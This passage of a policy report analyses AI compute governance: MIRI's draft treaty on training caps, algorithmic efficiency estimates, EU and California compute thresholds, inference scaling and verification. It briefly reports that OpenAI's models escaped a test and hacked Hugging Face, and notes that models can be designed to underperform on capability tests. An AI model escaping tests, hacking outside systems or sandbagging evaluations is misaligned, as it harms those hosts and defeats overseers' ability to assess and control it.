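Chinese developers have therefore stayed close behind, and may even have caught up a little, during four years of restrictions. This does not show that efficiency replaced the missing chips, because they also bought H800s and H20s, rented H100s abroad and learned from the outputs of American models. Since January 2026 they have also had a chance of buying H200s. Access to chips is also only one factor in the race. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, but its downloadable model Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders when it came out on 1 December,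 almost three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro had been.

The rule on overseas data centres may be a better test. If it works, and the government grants few licences for the H200, Chinese developers will have to depend much more on efficient algorithms and Huawei's chips. The gap over the next year or two should then show how far these can replace the American chips they have lost.

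## Compute caps and more efficient algorithms

As of December 2026 no international agreement caps the computing used to train AI. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 four of them published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce it, though the authors admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. These are its main limits:

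| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The last row covers post-training, the changes developers make to a model after its initial training (pre-training). Its limit is tighter because anyone can download many of today's large models, and no treaty could recall them.

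The cap is well below the amount of compute developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit the number of operations instead. But developers get more capability out of each operation every year.

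### Measuring efficiency

If an old training method needs 10^24 operations to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the new method is four times as efficient. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reported an early measurement of such gains: the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition model fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

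Language models are harder to compare over time, because each new generation soon gets nearly full marks on the old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

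That figure is uncertain. The newest Llama generation alone gives a factor of 20, the one before it gives 4, and the full range is 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group where most of these authors work, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The draft treaty uses an older figure of 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). A later estimate from MIRI itself, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is by far the highest.

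These rates give the time before a training run at the 10^24 cap would match a larger run of today:

years = log(today's compute ÷ 10^24) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | Source | To match a 10^25 run | To match a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years |
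| 60 | MIRI | 7 months | 13 months |

Six is the most reasonable of these figures for planning. MIRI's rate tracks the model that reaches a given level with the least compute, though other models may have reached that level already. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger "teacher" model, makes catching up easier than leading. In an early example from Epoch AI, a model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Under a cap, developers could still distill the models that existed when the treaty began. Once they had caught up, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress would probably slow.

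The coalition could respond by lowering the cap. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, it would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in about two and a half years to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft, can finish a run of 10^22 operations in about a week.

### How much computing do new ideas need?

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so a tight enough compute cap might also slow the search for more efficient algorithms. Peter Barnett, one of the draft treaty's four authors, tried to find out how tight the cap would have to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they were developed from.

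For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it, worked out how many operations went into every model trained for that paper, side experiments included, and added them up. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some papers gave too little detail, and he got a few of the missing figures from their authors. Four of the 36 show how much the requirements vary:

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
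|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's training among the memories of many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Makes a central step of the transformer faster | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so ZeRO needed the equivalent of 50 of them, but only very briefly. Nine of the 36 innovations were like this. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check that the results were as good.

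Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. About half used fewer operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide. He concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

The draft treaty is much looser than either of these caps. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, and all four innovations in the table used less than a tenth of that. The treaty also limits each training run, whereas Barnett's cap on operations covers everything a researcher does in a given period.

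However, developing new algorithms is taking more computing. Excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level may slow progress.

Barnett's figures could be far too low, because papers rarely report failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that experiments account for most of the cost of AI development, more than training the models that companies release. Barnett also left out later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. But researchers with little computing power would waste less of it, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for different ideas. His data come from years when the leading laboratories had plenty of computing power, so they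 can't show how much researchers would save this way.

The study also does not cover post-training, where much of the recent progress has occurred, or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A simpler problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, so half of the list could account for nearly all of the improvement or almost none of it. The transformer is probably the most valuable item, and its inventors needed only eight chips of a now obsolete type. Any cap under discussion would have allowed that research. But most of the transformer's benefit may appear only in models much larger than the ones its inventors trained.

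### Gains that depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues swapped out the improvements in a small modern model one by one, and found that these improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10 in total. According to earlier studies, improvements the team could not test, such as better data, added less than another factor of 10. That left a factor of more than 200 to explain.

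They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformers to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two trends to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was a correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. An influential 2020 rule had recommended too little text, partly because it was based on experiments with small models, and a larger study corrected it in 2022. At 2023 scale, the correction increased efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to a factor of about 3,400.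 For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, they put the total gain at a factor of only about 20.

The paper concludes that a developer who cannot scale up misses much of the benefit of existing algorithms. It also concludes that researchers limited to small experiments may overlook a better algorithm, because its advantage is still slight at that size. Limits on computing, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

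Their figures also allow a rough estimate of progress at a fixed amount of computing. After the transformer arrived in 2017, the remaining gains at 2023 scale were 3.7 × 2.6, or about 9.6, over six years, which is a factor of less than 1.5 a year. At that rate, it would take about 12 years, instead of two and a half, before a run at the 10^24 cap could match today's 10^26 run.

Twelve years is almost certainly too long, because the calculation leaves out better data and all of post-training. Epoch AI doubts that the transformer has changed enough since 2019 to explain the measured gains, and credits much of the difference to developers filtering their training text more carefully and generating some of it with other models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired models and datasets from different years in small experiments. On a simple reading of their result,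 most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from the data. A cap on training compute would do much less to stop people from improving a dataset.

Epoch AI also calls the extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and drew conclusions about models trained with roughly 100,000 times as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found little evidence that gains grow with scale, but it relied on published models, whose size and quality rose together over the years. The two are hard to separate without experiments, and nobody has published such an experiment at the scale of a leading model.

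Gundlach and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect, but their estimate of its size is less reliable. The direction matters less for the proposed cap than it first seems, because a limit of 10^24 is about 75 times the scale at which they calculated the factor of 3,400. Developers would therefore keep all of those gains and lose any further gains that appear only above the cap.

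### What a cap would add

Algorithms were improving long before anyone proposed a compute cap, and they would keep improving under one. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year with or without a treaty, the treaty has not redirected competition into algorithms, even though its limit constrains capability less every year.

Orders of magnitude make the comparison easier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. A cap would remove that growth. A sixfold efficiency gain is worth another 0.78 a year, so a cap that left efficiency alone would cut the combined rate of progress roughly in half. These are three invented outcomes:

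| Yearly efficiency gain under the cap | Change in orders of magnitude | Share of the lost growth redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.12 | 18% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.18 | −25% |

A compute cap gives companies an incentive to improve their algorithms, since a company barred from training a larger model has money and researchers to spare. But it would also have a harder time testing ideas at full scale, and it would get no benefit from ideas that work only at that scale. DeepSeek's experience under the American export controls offers little evidence that scarcity made its engineers more efficient overall.

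A cap would more clearly change the kind of algorithm that people look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

With the first formula, doubling A always doubles capability, but with the second, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If a cap holds T at 100 and A is already 100, doubling A does not increase capability. The second formula is an extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found. If it were true, a cap would eventually stop progress.

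But the paper also suggests that algorithms may work best at large scale because researchers have spent years looking for ones that do, knowing they would soon have more computing. Under a permanent cap, they would look for algorithms that do well at 10^24. Barnett expects a similar shift. This would be redirection in the strict sense, like that of designers under the naval treaties, who looked for the best possible ship of 10,000 tons. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, because developers with growing budgets have had little reason to look.

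Most of a compute cap's loss of effectiveness would come from algorithmic progress that would have happened without the treaty. This does little to support the case for the treaty, since the cap would eventually stop working either way.

### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues accept that a cap would become less effective over time, so they propose restricting research as well. Article VIII of the draft covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. The article also prohibits funding, teaching and publishing on banned topics. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

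They give three reasons why a cap on computing might not be enough. Ordinary progress in algorithms would let dangerous training runs use less and less computing, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller runs, until a home computer was enough. A sudden advance could have the same effect. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7, equal to two years of progress at the older rate. And a completely different approach to AI might need little computing at all. The draft treaty, which no one has signed yet, therefore covers more than today's methods, because a ban on machine learning alone might redirect researchers toward inventing something that falls outside the definition.

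The draft's main precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets. Since 1946, that law has made information about the design of atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A less strict example is the 1975 conference at which biologists agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA.

The threat to scientific freedom is a serious objection, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The ban would cover mathematics and software that thousands of people now publish openly, as well as teaching them. American courts have never settled whether secrecy by default is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would be narrow and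 that uncontrolled development threatens freedom more, by giving a few people control of an extremely powerful technology. This will persuade only readers who already share their view of the danger.

Enforcement looks harder still, because inspectors cannot see or count ideas as they can battleships and missile silos. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI in general "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Even the nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to make. A better training method still requires chips, but it reduces the number needed. By Barnett's count, about half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, a number the draft would leave unmonitored.

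Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside some organisations, and Article X protects whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. Tracking that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics.

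The approved list of techniques gives inspectors a better chance of detecting forbidden research. Anyone who wants to use a secret discovery in a run above 10^22 FLOP must show the code to inspectors from both the United States and China, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of such research. Nobody checks the code for smaller runs. The exemption for applications is another likely gap, since a method developed for robots or drug discovery may work just as well in a general model. Officials could move the exemption's boundary as such cases came up, but only after the discoveries had been made.

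A ban could still work reasonably well without catching everyone, because most researchers want a legal job, colleagues and credit for their work, and would lose all three by breaking it. The ban would probably slow progress a good deal in countries that enforced it, but much less in a secret government programme, where the state would protect its researchers from inspectors.

### AI systems as researchers

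Article IX assumes that research takes skilled people, and that there are few enough of them to watch. AI systems that can do the research undermine both assumptions. Companies already report that AI speeds up their research. A government that wanted to cheat could run many copies of a capable model in a data centre. Inspectors could not track these copies through conferences, job changes and interviews, as they might track human researchers.

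The draft would allow people to keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that those models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially by themselves, and warned that waiting would make a treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model more easily than they can tell what an existing model is working on. If the permitted models can find better algorithms, a cap on training also requires controls on how those models are used, which would be far more intrusive.

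Whether AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips is an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with two conditions. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that the people doing them don't slow progress. It also has to become efficient enough to do ever more research on the same chips, because each discovery is harder to make than the last. Tadepalli calculates a return on research effort for each condition, and in his model progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

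His central estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold, but his estimate for efficiency is much closer to it. He combines four estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale, while research staff have grown by 0.86 on the same scale. The return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to support the next doubling.

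Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns against treating that number as a probability. The share depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Like a compute cap, the model holds the number of chips fixed, but these are the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training the improved models, which a cap would limit. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a shortage of that computing would slow AI researchers just as it slows human ones, and the 49% is too high for a world with a cap. If most gains come from better data or from algorithms that suit small models, AI researchers could make the cap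 ineffective much sooner than the two and a half years implied by the current rate.

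## Training-compute thresholds and inference scaling

No government caps training compute, but several use it to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

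California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and its law, SB 53, also takes a company's revenue into account. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models.

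### Why legislators chose training compute

Like the drafters of MIRI's treaty, legislators care mainly about capabilities but set thresholds in training compute, which is easier to predict. A developer can estimate it in advance, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and it is so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, gives these reasons and recommends using a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

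The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow two ways of estimating training compute:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × top speed × share of top speed achieved

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Each method can be used to check the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the factor of ten between the EU and Californian thresholds.

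The EU counts the compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating private training data with other models, even if the developer discards some of the samples. It doesn't count the compute used to run the model after release. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission admits training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best approach for now.

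### Duties instead of bans

Both thresholds are still in force, and it is legal to exceed either. The EU's duties for large models have applied since August 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the main delays were to rules on high-risk uses of AI, according to the European Parliament's summary *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for large models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

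Moses points out that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. That may change, because in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory outside checks and kill switches. The state released its next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

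A developer therefore has much less reason to stay below these thresholds than it would have under a cap. A cap on model size would force it to find another way to compete, but a threshold only adds duties, which it can carry out while still training the larger model. A company that trains with 10^26 FLOP would have to give up 90% of its training compute to get down to the EU's threshold, just to avoid some tests and reports. In August 2026, OpenAI even asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the request came after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

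The incentive is strongest for a developer just above the threshold. One that plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the EU's threshold by cutting training compute by a sixth, and would lose little capability. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds put "selective pressure" on developers to choose methods that need less training compute. A threshold might discourage merging two separately trained models, for instance, because merging could add their training compute together without doubling capability.

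It may be easier to get the threshold moved than to redesign a model. France and Germany pushed the EU to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Inference scaling means spending more computing each time a model is used, which can improve its answers without further training. One method is longer reasoning. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and can break a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach. Each step adds tokens, and each token requires more computing. On some mathematics and science tests, an ordinary model of similar size would need about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model.

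The other method is to let the model try many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one right answer in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A weaker model that solves it 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts to do as well. But someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested and much harder when it is a business plan. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and more attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving.

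### Ord's two arguments

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, the philosopher Toby Ord gives two arguments that inference scaling could undermine laws based on training compute.

Ord's first point is that developers and users can add capability after training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much computing for inference and perform like a model trained with 10^27. It would then match models well above both thresholds while remaining below them. Few people could afford this for everyday use, so Ord expects it first on a small number of important tasks, where someone might spend 100,000 times the usual amount. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord accepts that performance often plateaus as computing increases, but developers are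 finding ways to push the plateau further out.

The second argument is that compute-heavy inference can produce data for training a better model of the same size. A developer lets a model reason for a long time, then trains a new version to give equally good answers immediately. The developer then has the new version reason for a long time to produce even better training answers, and repeats the process.

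Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. An untrained network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through thousands of possible continuations to choose each move. It then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen, which improved the moves it suggested in the next round of games. After 40 days and 29 million games, it was far stronger than any human. The final network played at a professional level even without the search.

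Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A count that left out inference during training would have missed more than 99% of the computing. The EU's count would include that inference, so repeated rounds of inference and training could push a model over the threshold. Ord worries that the Act requires oversight only once the developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could complete many rounds privately before then.

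It is unclear whether the process works as well for language models. Ord notes that it might stall quickly or need larger models at each step, and that no laboratory was known to have succeeded with it when he wrote.

Distillation leaves a simpler gap in the EU's count because the guidelines exclude the computing used to train the teacher model. A company could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private and release a smaller student whose count stays below 10^25. Of the teacher's computing, only the part used to generate the student's private training data would count toward the student's total.

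### The exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the best test so far of Ord's first argument. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it for a fellowship at MIRI, with Peter Barnett as his mentor. He matched scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The four benchmarks covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, very hard academic questions and reasoning about long documents. He grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

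Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off in every half-year period he examined. Newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results still required a lot of training compute and a lot of tokens.

He also worked out how much extra inference makes up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both rates fall within the range of 1 to 2 that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023.

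The error matters more over larger gaps. This is how many times more tokens a model would need if the same rate continued:

| Reduction in training compute | At the rate from the GPQA figures | At the rate stated in the post |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 times | 25 times |
| 100 times | about 200 times | about 630 times |
| 1,000 times | about 3,000 times | about 16,000 times |

Ord's example, in which 10,000 times more inference makes up for 1,000 times less training, falls between the two columns. But scores level off, so the rate probably does not continue that far. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that this slightly weakens Ord's first argument, and that regulators should still allow for some gain from inference when setting a threshold.

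Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference, because each one takes less computing on a smaller model. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, roughly as the 2022 study of the best balance between size and data recommends, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be about a third the size of one trained with 10^25. Generating fourteen times as many tokens on the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as many operations, so token counts overstate the extra computing needed to substitute inference for training.

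Another weakness is that most of the comparisons are between models that also differ in their data and training methods. Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a fairer comparison. The larger one had about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, so longer reasoning widened the gap between them. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. For the harder tasks, which are probably the ones regulators worry about most, inference seems to be a poor substitute for training.

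The study leaves out repeated attempts, so it may understate what a determined user could achieve. It also has little data, and its training-compute figures for most private models are estimates.

Ruiloba Portilla has only indirect evidence on Ord's second argument. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year, though his estimates vary widely. This makes it much cheaper to generate training data through long reasoning, but it doesn't show that developers repeat the process as AlphaGo Zero did.

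### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's view. They agree with Ord that inference has weakened the link between training compute and capability. Yet they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, while Ord suggests that a law with a 10^26 threshold could add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose developers have prepared them for long reasoning.

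Erben and colleagues disagree with Ord because they want the threshold to do different things. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since regulators have too few staff to examine many more. The best models combine heavy training with heavy inference, so a high training-compute threshold would still cover them, and Ruiloba Portilla's results support this. Ord is also concerned with models that reach a dangerous level of capability, regardless of how many better ones exist. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon after enough reasoning, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss it.

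Erben and colleagues exclude inference after release because they regard it as something users add later, outside the developer's control. This is not convincing for a model such as o1, because OpenAI trained it to reason at length, runs it on its own computers and decides how much reasoning to offer customers.

The European Commission can also classify a model below the EU's training-compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows why this might be necessary. According to *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, R1 matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Ord notes that SB 53 doesn't allow California to rely on capabilities in this way.

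### Other units

Counting all the inference a model uses would mostly measure its popularity. A model with hundreds of millions of users can consume more computing in use than in training, even if each answer is short and harmless. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers instead declare the longest reasoning they allow for a single request and test the model for dangerous capabilities at that setting. This resembles the arms treaties' rule of counting each missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with.

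The proposal works best when the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads a model can run it for as long as they like. A limit on each request would also do little to restrain an AI agent, which may make hundreds of requests to complete one task.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they can only be run after training. The results depend on how testers word their questions, and a developer can design a model to do badly on purpose. They also depend on the amount of inference, since a model that looks safe after a minute of reasoning may not be safe after a day of it. The EU's code of practice for these models already requires developers to take inference into account. Tests probably work better as a second step than as a replacement for the threshold. Regulators would use training compute to choose which models to test, then use the results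 to decide what happens next.

A law could also regulate the developer instead of each model. Ord thinks this would help with powerful models that a company uses only internally, since the company's duties wouldn't depend on releasing them. But a rule based on company size could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in basing the threshold on the cost of training. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, but that cost falls as chips improve, and there is no agreed rule on whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

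The least disruptive option is to keep counting training compute and update the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, or setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Regulators have reason to lower it because algorithms are becoming more efficient, and to raise it because their staff is limited. A threshold tied to the largest run would continue to cover the leading models, but it would rise every year, so models above it at release would later fall below it even though their capabilities had not changed.

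In practice the EU has been slow to update the threshold. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Has a threshold moved anyone to inference?

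Developers had strong commercial and technical reasons to return to inference scaling, although the timing also makes redirection look possible. OpenAI announced o1 nine months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but AlphaGo Zero had already shown the value of inference in 2017. Ord reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest practical gains, possibly because developers were running out of good training data. Longer reasoning gave them another way to improve their products, and OpenAI could charge ten times as much for access to the version that reasoned longest.

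The companies that adopted reasoning models kept using large amounts of training compute. xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on the post-training of Grok 4 alone, ten times the EU threshold for a model's entire training, which suggests that it was not trying to avoid regulation.

The size of recent models is even better evidence. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold would choose the size that gives the most capability for a given amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking relative to that size by about 42% a year. Developers train small models on far more text than the 2022 study recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. This uses extra training compute to save on inference, the opposite of what a training threshold would encourage.

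Neither Ord nor Ruiloba Portilla describes any developer that turned to inference to avoid a training-compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 is the most plausible candidate, since it combined long reasoning with training below the EU's threshold. But DeepSeek was short of chips and has said that it wants to use more training compute. By contrast, Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below the limits in US export rules.

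The evidence therefore suggests that training compute is becoming an outdated measure, not that the thresholds redirected competition. Training compute is a weaker indicator of what a model can do than it was in 2023, and this would have happened without the AI Act or SB 53. Some developers may have trimmed a training run to stay just below 10^25 FLOP, but this would be hard to detect because the EU accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

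A cap would create a much stronger incentive. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could not legally train a new model with 10^26, but it could let a permitted model reason for longer. At the rate from the GPQA figures, that model would need about 200 times as many tokens to make up the difference, if scores did not level off first. Developers would have good reason to look for ways to prevent that. Any extra inference they used because of the cap would be redirection in the strict sense.

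## Computing that an agreement does not monitor

To check compliance with a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to know where the powerful chips are, who runs them, and whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for users (inference). *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computing, its location and its division between training and inference among the things governments could verify now or soon.

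Earlier treaties covered weapons that were easier to recognise. A battleship had heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carried, so the naval powers of 1922 relied on their own intelligence services instead of inspections. A missile silo looked nothing like the launch pad of a space rocket.

Large data centres, like missile silos, are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as an independent check on these sites, and Epoch AI estimates their computing power from such pictures and from permits. But a photograph of the roof does not show whether a data centre is being used to experiment on models, train them or serve users. Under SALT I, photographs similarly could not show the warheads inside a silo, but each side could observe the other's flight tests. A developer can train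 a model without showing anyone and switch the same chips to other work an hour later.

### Uses that look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined attempts to limit 24 military technologies. It found that agreement is harder when outsiders cannot easily tell military use from civilian use, and when armed forces and companies use the technology for many different things.

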